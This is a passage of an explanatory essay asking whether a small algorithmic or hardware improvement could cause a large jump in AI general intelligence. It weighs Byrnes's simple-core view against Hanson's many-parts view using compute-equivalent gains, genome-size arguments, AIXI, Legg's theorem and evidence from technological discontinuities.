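# Could a small algorithmic or hardware improvement produce a large jump in general intelligence?

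## What counts as a small change and a large jump

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can improve because its designers find a better method, engineers build a faster chip, or somebody spends more money on it. Most of these improvements are modest, and researchers have long disagreed about whether a modest one could greatly increase a system's general intelligence in a single step. Part of the disagreement is about words, since people often use "small change" and "large jump" to refer to different quantities.

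General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated fields, including new ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization means steering events towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do this only on a chessboard. Bees make hives and beavers make dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a honeycombed dam. Yudkowsky warned that this definition was part of his own theory, and there is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so researchers use stand-ins, mostly taken from how people build AI models.

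### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as layers of simple connected units, with a number, called a weight, for the strength of each connection. During training, a computer works through a large body of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, so nobody has to write the model's behaviour by hand. Using the trained model to respond to a request is called inference.

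The compute for each stage is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. In this field, the word covers the design of the network and the rule that adjusts its weights, and people often also use it for how the training data is prepared.

A language model, the kind behind chatbots, starts by training on one task, predicting the next piece of text. Its average error is called the loss, and lower is better. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, trained a toy model on 32,000 first names, one letter at a time. The loss at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the letter that came next, so a model that gives the right letter a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. Guessing at random among the 27 possible symbols gives a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. A thousand training steps brought the loss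 down to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing among roughly eleven equally likely symbols.

### Four senses of "small"

Karpathy's program is small in the sense that its code is short. Its 200 lines contain a complete procedure for training and running a language model, and in Karpathy's view everything else in a commercial model is "just efficiency". The program still leaves out a lot. It has 4,192 adjustable numbers and produces plausible names, whereas modern language models have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. A short program can also take a long time to find, and Karpathy presents this one as the result of a decade spent simplifying.

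Other changes are small because trying them takes little or no further training, though using them can be expensive. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that improve a model after its main training. One method is to ask the model to work out its answer "step by step". This needs no further training, and on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) it helped as much as multiplying the training compute by more than nine, but it made each answer about ten times as expensive to produce. Another method adds a checking program that rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best one. Preparing the checker took about 0.05% of the original training compute, and the gain on a mathematics benchmark matched that from more than 26 times the training compute, but running costs rose about two-hundredfold.

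A small change can also be a slight adjustment to one setting, such as how a developer splits a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more training text. "Chinchilla rebalancing", named after a model, changed the ratio between the two and required almost no change to the code. Yet Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, names it as one of two changes behind most of the efficiency gains in one comparison of older and newer language models.

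Finally, a change can be numerically small, such as a chip that is twice as fast or a method that needs half the compute. Such a change may still be large in other ways. A new generation of chips takes years of work and enormous sums of money, even though hardware improves only gradually over the long run. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better hardware increases compute per dollar by about 1.5 times a year. At least on some tests, adding three words to a question has helped more than several years of hardware improvement at that rate.

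### Three senses of "large jump"

One way to measure a jump is in years of progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure substantially above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. On one rating list for chess programs, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years. The method requires a past trend, and drawing that trend takes some judgment.

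Another way is to translate the improvement into compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer could cut compute, after an improvement, and still get the same performance. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance.
2. Apply the improvement to a model with the same training compute and measure again.
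3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the better score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

An improvement is equivalent to five times the compute on a given test if the old method would need five times as much compute to get the same score. Researchers can also hold compute fixed and measure how much capability rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports progress both ways.

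The compute-equivalent gain puts very different improvements on one scale, but its size depends on the test used to measure it. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, went through extra training on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences between answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this extra training took about 0.31% of the original compute and improved instruction following as much as multiplying the original compute by more than 3,900 would have. On some other language benchmarks the equivalent factor was more than 130, and on many there was no gain. A jump in general intelligence would have to raise scores on tests that have little in common, as extra training compute usually does.

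These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their numbers are lower bounds worked out from other people's results. Using a single number for each improvement also means assuming that it helps small and large models by the same factor, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes.

The remaining sense of "large jump" is a new kind of ability. If a model does its old work on a tenth of the compute, its owner can run ten copies on the compute that one used to need, but ten copies may be no closer to doing a task that none of them can do alone. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates the two in a model of AI research, defining efficiency as research output per unit of compute and capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Simpler economic models merge them, which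 implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Measuring jumps in years of progress works badly for new abilities, because the first rise above zero counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts treats these cases separately, since every measure that starts at zero has to rise above it at some point. For example, the first scooter of a given brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, but it isn't a major advance in transport.

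### Turning a gain into years

A compute-equivalent gain can be converted into years of progress by comparing it with a trend. If the trend is an r-fold improvement per year, a G-fold gain equals log G ÷ log r years of progress. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, so that a given performance takes a third of the compute it took the year before. A single change that doubles efficiency then equals log 2 ÷ log 3 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. A tenfold gain equals log 10 ÷ log 3, or about two years and one month.

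| Yearly trend | Worth of a twofold gain | Worth of a tenfold gain | Gain that equals ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (compute per dollar) | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 58 times |
| 3 times (algorithms, common estimate) | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 59,000 times |
| 10 times (algorithms, higher estimate) | 3.6 months | 1 year | 10 billion times |

An advance's size in years of progress depends on the trend it is measured against. A chip that doubles compute per dollar counts for nearly three times as many years as an algorithm that doubles efficiency, although either one doubles what a budget can buy. The faster algorithms improve in general, the fewer years any one of them counts for. AI Impacts considers discontinuities of more than about ten years rare in the history of technology. Against a trend of threefold improvement per year, one algorithm would need a compute-equivalent gain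 of about 59,000 to reach that mark. Two people can agree that an idea made training ten times cheaper and still disagree about whether it was a huge leap or progress that arrived two years early.

The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency doubled about every eight months. Epoch AI gives that estimate a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. A tenfold gain equals more than five and a half years of progress at the slow end and less than seven months at the fast end. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about tenfold, with 80% confidence in a range from 2-fold to 50-fold, and says the guess might change from day to day. The figure of seven and a half months is best taken as an illustration of the method.

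### One jump or a faster climb

Suppose efficiency triples every year, and one change doubles it overnight. On a logarithmic graph, the line jumps and then climbs as steeply as before, so the field stays seven and a half months ahead of schedule. If each gain instead speeds up the next, the line keeps getting steeper and may never jump. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though a fast enough loop would look much like one from the outside. Many arguments about "sudden" progress in AI confuse a one-time jump with a feedback loop, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

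There are three main views on what a single change could do. The first is that general intelligence has a simple core, a short learning algorithm that people have yet to find, and that finding it could produce a very large jump. The second is that intelligence consists of a great many parts, so improving any one of them does little for the whole. The third is that weaker versions of any powerful idea arrive first, and by the time the idea works well, its rivals are only slightly worse. The second and third views are compatible.

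The argument in its present form goes back to late 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts. They disagreed in particular about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom". There were no large language models to measure at the time. When Yudkowsky reviewed the evidence in 2013, it still came largely from human evolution, the growth of computing power and the record of chess programs.

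## The view that general intelligence has a simple core

This view combines two claims: that a short learning algorithm, given enough experience, would be sufficient for general intelligence, and that nobody has found it yet. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. They might think, for example, that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is already the simple core and only needed to be scaled up.

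In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) defends both claims. He calls the missing algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and takes the human brain as proof that it exists. He admits that most of his colleagues consider a scenario close to his very unlikely or already disproved.

### The brain as an existence proof

By Byrnes's definition, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. No AI could do this in 2025, and he doubts that language models ever will. But people can do it, so he reasons that some algorithm can too.

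Byrnes locates that algorithm in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. He regards the whole sheet as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. If so, a patch of cortex handles vision because signals from the eyes arrive there, and the same patch could have learned to handle sound. An experiment on ferrets supports this. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rerouted nerve fibres from the eye into the hearing pathway of newborn ferrets. As adults, the ferrets responded to signals along that route as light, though vision through it was coarser than normal.

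The cortex is only approximately uniform. The motor cortex has almost no fourth layer, and the main visual area packs its cells much more densely than other areas do. As Byrnes acknowledges, the cortex also works with deeper structures such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia. Whatever language models lack could lie in those structures. In that case, he falls back on treating the whole brain as the algorithm, since its design still has to fit into the genome.

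All eight billion people have basically the same brain design. Without any change to it, people invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection with life on the African savannah. A person can also get better at controlling a new kind of robot with a few hours of practice, using the same brain. Byrnes expects the same of AGI. He thinks a single design would simply learn each field, so nobody would need to do research to adapt AI to robotics or industrial design. Even other people who expect very powerful AI often disagree with him on this, and imagine AI systems doing that research.

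Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. With a complete and correct theory, somebody could write a program that sees, reasons and founds companies, but no theory has led to such a program. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. This assumes that engineers are not already using the algorithm under another name. But the neuroscientist Beren Millidge thinks that machine learning has already uncovered much of how the cortex works.

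### From one graphics card to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card, or something like it, could run the algorithm with human ability at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He also guesses that training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in about 23 days, which is close to the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects. One gaming card at about 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than six years. Byrnes speaks of "many months" on a single card, which implies closer to a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

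Byrnes does not defend these figures in the essay, and says they rest largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. A more cautious estimate still leaves room for a large saving. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 10²⁴ operations, which is fifty times Byrnes's figure but a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. The difficulty in achieving this saving is finding the right software.

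Whether a jump is sudden depends more on how much further research it needs than on how much compute. Byrnes expects a long struggle before the new kind of AI is clearly relevant, meaning that people use it widely for intellectual work or that many see it as a path to AGI. From that point, he expects 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, which he defines as a system that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He estimates that this would take at most about two years of calendar time, and does not rule out a single training run that reaches both points within a week. He reads *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress.

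His main reason for such a low number is the simple core itself, but he also relies on a difference in how the systems learn. A language model gets most of its power from imitating human text, which makes it useful early and, in his view, limits it to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work its way up without this help, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. By the time it could do anything impressive, most of the hard research would be over. Byrnes gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and created a sign language of their own. A language model trained on text without grammar would not start producing grammar. (Small AI agents that learn by trial and error in a shared simulated world have invented simple signalling systems, as Mordatch and Abbeel found in *Emergence of Grounded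 Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), but those agents were not learning by imitation either.)

He also thinks intelligence could go well above the human level. Engineers could add neurons, raise the speed, or make copies and merge what the copies have learned. If progress stalled, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would make sense once someone understood the broad outline.

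A thousandfold saving in compute equals 6.3 years of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year, or three years if they improve tenfold. Both are below the ten-year mark for a rare discontinuity. Byrnes expects a larger gain because he thinks no amount of compute would let a language model do the same work. If so, the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value. The size of the jump therefore depends almost entirely on whether he is right about language models.

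### Other researchers who think an idea is missing

Yudkowsky has long believed that better algorithms bring larger returns than bigger brains or faster chips. He also put great weight on AI systems improving their own algorithms, which Byrnes thinks misses the point. Byrnes thinks an AI that does excellent AI research would be relying on a competence that carries over to every other field, so the disputed jump in general intelligence would already have happened. He therefore expects a sudden jump even if no AI ever works on its own design.

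Two other researchers also think that current systems lack something basic, though neither has endorsed Byrnes's numbers. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He said that models generalise far worse than people and that human learning proves a better method is possible. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company. In early 2026 he was still arguing that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack an adequate model of the physical world.

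However, a missing idea need not be a simple core, since several missing ideas could each bring a modest gain. LeCun's proposed design has several cooperating modules, and in 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI would come through gradual progress rather than as an event.

### How much the genome can hold

The best-known argument that the core must be short compares the size of the human genome with the number of connections in the brain. The genome has about 3.1 billion positions, each holding one of four chemical letters. Recording a letter takes two bits, so the genome can hold 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells. Recording a single bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome therefore cannot list the connections individually and must instead contain rules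 for growing a brain and for changing the connections through experience.

The real limit is probably much lower, because most of the genome seems to do little. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimates how much of the genome natural selection preserves, which lowers the limit to about 64 megabytes. That amount also has to specify the liver, the skeleton and the rest of the body.

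Even 64 megabytes, at 40 characters a line, would hold 1.6 million lines of code, about 8,000 times the length of Karpathy's program for training and running a small language model. A design of that size could have thousands of specialised parts. The genome limit therefore means that the genome can't specify every detail of a mind, but it falls far short of showing that a few principles are enough. To show that, Byrnes needs the claim that the cortex is nearly uniform.

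The calculation also leaves out what the genome relies on. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery that reads the genome, and the physics and chemistry of growing tissue produce much structure that genes don't have to encode. An engineer who wanted to copy the brain's design into a computer would have to simulate this process or find a substitute, so the size of the genome may understate how much information the engineer would need.

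By adulthood, a brain has taken in far more information than the genome could have given it, so the genome resembles the code that trains an AI model, and the adult brain resembles the trained model. The training code for a language model is also short, so the limit set by the genome gives no reason to prefer the brain's algorithm to the transformer. The brain has a clearer advantage in how little experience it needs. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) puts the most words a child has heard by the age of 13 at roughly 100 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), some 150,000 times as many. Children also see, touch and move, so the two figures are not fully comparable, but the gap is the best evidence that much better learning algorithms are possible.

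Evolution may explain part of that gap. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, noted that many animals can do a great deal soon after birth. He argued that evolution had in effect done much of the learning, and that the genome passes on the results as compressed rules for wiring the brain. If he is right, the brain's algorithm could be short and still very hard to find, because it would contain the results of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error.

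The calculation also leaves out culture. Billions of people contributed to the invention of the rocket over thousands of years, each starting from what others had worked out, and a person who grew up without that knowledge would not get far. Byrnes partly allows for this by speaking of groups of AGIs as well as single ones. But a new algorithm on one graphics card would at first be more like a gifted child than a civilisation, and it would need access to human knowledge, or a lot of time, before it could do anything comparable to inventing the rocket.

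### Short definitions that nobody can compute

In theory, a completely general learner can be very short. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method, now called Solomonoff induction, for predicting any sequence of symbols. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far. A program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so every additional bit halves the weight, and the programs then vote on the next symbol. Written as a formula, with ℓ(p) for the length of program p in bits, the weight of a sequence x is:

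M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the symbol a comes next is M(xa) ÷ M(x). Suppose the sequence so far is "01" repeated fifty times. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" fifty times and then only ones, and it is longer because it must specify where to switch. If the difference is 10 bits, the second program gets about a thousandth of the first one's weight, and the method assigns a high probability to 0.

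Solomonoff later proved a limit on this method's total error. If the sequence comes from a computable process whose shortest description takes k bits, the expected squared errors of all the predictions add up to no more than about 0.35 × k, however long the sequence continues. Apart from a limited number of bad predictions, the method does almost as well as somebody who knew the process from the start.

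The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the idea to action in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards, and treats every program consistent with them as a possible description of its surroundings. It then follows the plan π that maximises:

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(π, q), summed over all programs q that fit the history so far

R(π, q) is the total reward the plan π would earn, up to some fixed future time, if q were the true description. A plan can include different responses to different observations. The definition takes a few lines and applies unchanged to chess, cooking or physics.

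No computer can carry it out. Calculating the weights requires knowing which programs will produce the observed symbols. Some programs run forever and print nothing, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Hutter also defined a computable version, which considers only programs up to a set length and stops each one after a set number of steps, but it still requires far too much computation to be practical. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, strings of 100 bits, and 100 bits can hold only about a dozen characters of text. Running each string for a single step would take about 60,000 times as many operations as training GPT-4.

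Researchers can make AIXI practical by giving up most of its generality. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) replaced the set of all programs with a narrow family of prediction models and sampled possible futures at random instead of examining them all. The resulting agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man. AIXI shows that generality does not need a long definition, but the definition is short partly because it ignores how much computation the agent would need, and a useful learner has to work with limited computation.

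### Why powerful computable predictors are complex

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether there could be a compromise, a predictor that is short and very powerful but that a computer can actually run. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that there is a strict limit. He measured the complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, as the length in bits of the shortest program for it. In his terms, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes on it. The core of the proof is short:

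1. Take any computable predictor p.
2. Write a program that builds a sequence of zeros and ones. At each step it runs p on the sequence so far and adds the opposite of whatever p predicts.
3. On this sequence, p is wrong every time.
4. The program consists of p plus a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p, by some constant c.
5. If p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, this sequence must be more complex than n. So the complexity of p must be greater than n − c.

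A predictor that can learn all sequences up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Legg also showed that predictors close to this minimum complexity exist. But for any given consistent system of mathematical axioms, there is a level of complexity above which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor has the required power, even one that does.

Legg's theorem is compatible with a simple core, because it concerns predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity, including those designed to defeat them. People are generally intelligent but do not meet that standard, since a few lines of code can generate pseudo-random numbers that no person will ever learn to predict. A useful mind has to cope with the regularities that the world contains, and the theorem sets no minimum length for a program that can do that.

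The theorem also counts everything a predictor contains when it begins predicting. A short learning algorithm that has trained on trillions of words has become a predictor with hundreds of billions of weights, which may be very complex by Legg's measure. A simple learning algorithm could therefore produce a complicated mind, as the genome calculation also suggests. But the theorem rules out unlimited predictive power from a simple algorithm alone. A computable system that must predict more and more kinds of sequence has to contain more information, whether its designers put it there or it learned it from data.

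Neither AIXI nor Legg's theorem shows how well a short, fast program can learn to solve ordinary problems. The only real evidence on that comes from brains and existing AI systems.

### Rival designs that only match the transformer

If a much better learning algorithm is within reach, researchers who try alternatives to the transformer might have found signs of it. Their designs include RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM, which handle long texts differently. At similar sizes, these designs roughly match the transformer at predicting text, and none is clearly better. Critics of the simple-core view infer that the choice of design matters little and that most further progress will come from scale and data.

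But the rivals resemble the transformer in almost everything except the design of the network. Their developers train them on the same kind of text to predict what comes next, and adjust the weights by the same basic method. Any of these similarities could explain the shared limit. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to learn in an entirely different way, so on his view it is unsurprising that different networks perform about equally when they all learn by imitation.

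Byrnes (2026) describes a similar pattern in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he argues that changes to the core learning algorithm after the transformer arrived probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026. He thinks this supports his view, because it suggests that people quickly get close to the best that a given approach allows, so a new approach would also reach its full strength quickly. He does not consider this strong evidence, and he describes himself as far from an expert on the subject. The near-tie between designs does weaken one version of the simple-core view, in which a clever new network trained in the usual way suddenly leaps ahead, but it has little bearing on whether a new way of learning could do so.

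In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts for the sake of argument that the core is simple, but denies that this makes the research short. He points out that the core of modern language models is also simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet getting from the basic idea to current systems took many years of work. He also thinks the brain looks much more complicated than a language model. Byrnes replies that he cannot see what would slow the new approach down once it had begun to work. Greenblatt has the stronger argument, because language models are a real example of a simple idea that needed long development, while the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years has no comparable precedent. The closest is AlphaZero, which only had to master board games.

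### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

Byrnes thinks a simple core could still be undiscovered, though the most natural objection is that somebody would have found it by now, given the money at stake. He concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely arrive many years later than they could have, but gives some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which was still unproved in June 2025 despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame. He takes this to mean that the problem is hard, but sees no reason to infer that the proof must be complicated, since many proofs look elegant once found.

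On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check of all 175,187 files and found no errors.

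Byrnes's narrow point still holds. A proof existed for 167 years before anyone found it, despite large rewards for doing so, and the long wait was no evidence against its existence. But the example supports him only weakly, because most mathematicians already believed that the hypothesis was true and expected a proof eventually, whereas people disagree about whether intelligence has a simple core.

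The evidence on simplicity is mixed. Five days after the release of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Czech technology site Root.cz reported that the proof had already shrunk from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (miho, *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*), so the first version was about 230 times as long as necessary. Alpöge first said that a written-out paper would run to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later called that figure a joke and said that most of the material was probably unnecessary and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

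Versions of the proof for human readers are still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out one of the bounds it needs. Byrnes may still be right that a long-sought proof can be fairly simple, but the first one to work was enormous. If a core of intelligence exists, its first working version could be just as clumsy, and would then probably need far more than one graphics card.

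Byrnes also imagined a critic who said that companies would surely have solved the problem if they had spent billions of dollars on it, as they had on AI. He replied that this might be true but was not necessarily so. The AI that companies spent those billions on later helped to solve the problem. As recently as August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by Claude, although the attempt improved a known result about how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfy the hypothesis. Forecasters did not expect the proof so soon. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), forecasts on Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July and to about 2035 just before the announcement.

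A powerful learning algorithm could be discovered just as unexpectedly. In 2025 it was easy to believe that researchers had overlooked a much better way of learning. But if AI systems as capable as the ones that proved the Riemann hypothesis search for one for several years and find nothing, that will be harder to believe, and the critic's argument will be stronger.

The proof is stronger evidence against another part of Byrnes's case. In 2025 he expected language models to help with the search for a new kind of AI only in the way that search engines and programming libraries help. Alpöge's account of his work with Claude, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes a contribution to research at the highest level, which no search engine has made. Alpöge chose the problem and guided Claude towards a promising combination of two ideas. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him and suggested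 a central step that he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

The proof does not refute Byrnes's main forecast, that language models will never reach superintelligence. His test is whether AI can carry out a long, open-ended project, such as building a large company, without guidance. A mathematician guided the work on the proof, and a computer could check the result. Still, Byrnes declined to argue for the forecast in his essay, so readers have little besides his judgment to support it, and the proof is a reason to trust that judgment less.

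Learning algorithms are also fairly easy to test, because a developer can train a small system with a new algorithm and measure how well it does. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, reacted to the proof by saying that the methods behind it should carry over to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better. If a simple core exists, a language model may well find it.

Byrnes was not sure it mattered whether a language model invented the new algorithm, because his concern was the world after the discovery. But it matters a good deal for the size of the jump. A language model that could invent a far better learning algorithm would already be an exceptional researcher, so the jump from existing AI to the new system would be smaller. The discovery would also probably happen inside a company with enormous computing resources, many of which could run the new algorithm immediately.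 The new system's rise could therefore be very fast, even though the AI it replaced was already powerful.

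## The view that intelligence is built from many parts

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that there is any one big discovery about intelligence left to make. He thinks a mind is a large stock of tools, most of them useful for only a few kinds of task, so a better tool improves the tasks that use it and has little effect on other tasks.

In a passage from *The Age of Em*, reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Hanson describes the scenario he argues against. A small team, with tiny resources by world standards, finds one big innovation in AI software design, applies it to its own system and quickly pulls ahead of everyone else. Hanson does not say this is impossible, but he says it would require a kind of innovation that hardly ever occurs.

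### A mind as a stock of tools

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson expects intelligence to resemble other collections of tools, in which most of the value lies in a great many specific tools and little in the most general ones. He sees this pattern in what people learn at school, what they learn at work and what gives one company an edge over another. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be minor because they will improve minor tools. If intelligence had ten pieces, each would be big and finding one would matter enormously, but "if there's 100,000 pieces, it's not simple".

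Hanson also thinks that clever people disagree with him because they see intelligence as whatever made the mathematician John von Neumann so brilliant, and imagine he was better in about five ways, not 100,000. Academics, in his view, like to reduce a subject to a few powerful ideas. He thinks there is much better data on competition between organisms and between firms, where success comes from many small things.

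People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is an obvious objection to this view because it suggests a single general ability. Hanson replies that this would happen without any such ability if each task used many parts of the mind. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made the same point in 1916, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a mind has N modules whose quality varies independently from person to person, and a person's score on a task is the total quality of n modules picked at random for that task. Two tasks will share about n²/N modules, so their scores will have a correlation of about n/N. With 1,000 modules and 300 per task, the correlation is 0.3, even though no module is used in every task.

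In this model, improving one module by one standard deviation raises the score on each task that uses it by 1/√300, or about 0.06 standard deviations. The other 70% of tasks don't improve. This is the purest form of the many-parts view, and it assumes that the modules' contributions add up. If a task instead fails whenever its weakest module fails, repairing one bad module could raise many scores at once.

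### Lumpiness and the citation test

Hanson calls the disputed quantity lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes from a few big innovations rather than many small ones. Lumpiness affects forecasts of when a technology will arrive as well as the size of jumps. Suppose the average estimate for some technology is 200 years. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, it has about a 0.5% chance of arriving next year. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it might take 10% more or less than 200 years, and it almost certainly won't arrive next year.

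His general evidence is the literature on innovation, which he reads as showing that most of the value comes from small improvements. One example is a graph of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800, where the biggest jumps are a small part of the total rise. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work well, which spreads out their effect.

In 2018 he proposed using citations to check whether AI research is an exception. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so in a field with unusually big advances, citations should be spread unusually unequally. He expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields.

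Hanson relied on a finding, reported in *Science* that March, that the spread of citations has nearly the same shape in most disciplines once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. For example, a paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 3. The scores roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. Hanson told AI Impacts that even mathematics fits this pattern, despite its reputation for a few deep results.

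The shared curve is more unequal than he suggests in his summary. If the natural logarithms of the citation counts have a variance of 1.3, which is typical for such data, the most-cited 10% of papers receive about 44% of all citations and the top 1% receive about 12%. But the most-cited paper out of 10,000 would receive only about 0.4%. Citations are therefore limited evidence that minor work produces most of the value, and better evidence that no one paper matters much to a whole field.

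Hanson pointed out a weakness in the test. Researchers may cite papers by rank, so that the best paper of the year gets the same attention whether it was a breakthrough or only slightly better than the next one. The citation curves would then match however much the fields differed in lumpiness. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence before he believed it. Still, a measure that comes out the same for nearly every field is not much use for finding an exceptional one. Researchers also cite papers for being useful. For example, one of the most cited papers ever written, from 1951, describes how to measure the protein in a solution. Hanson later suggested that the value of patents might be more relevant.

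### Ten large jumps in other technologies

A more direct way to measure lumpiness is to track how technologies perform over time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), whose final counts date from April 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas. The researchers searched for inventions with a reputation for sudden progress, asked the public for more, and then looked for measures with enough historical data. Because they selected for jumps, they describe their results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends.

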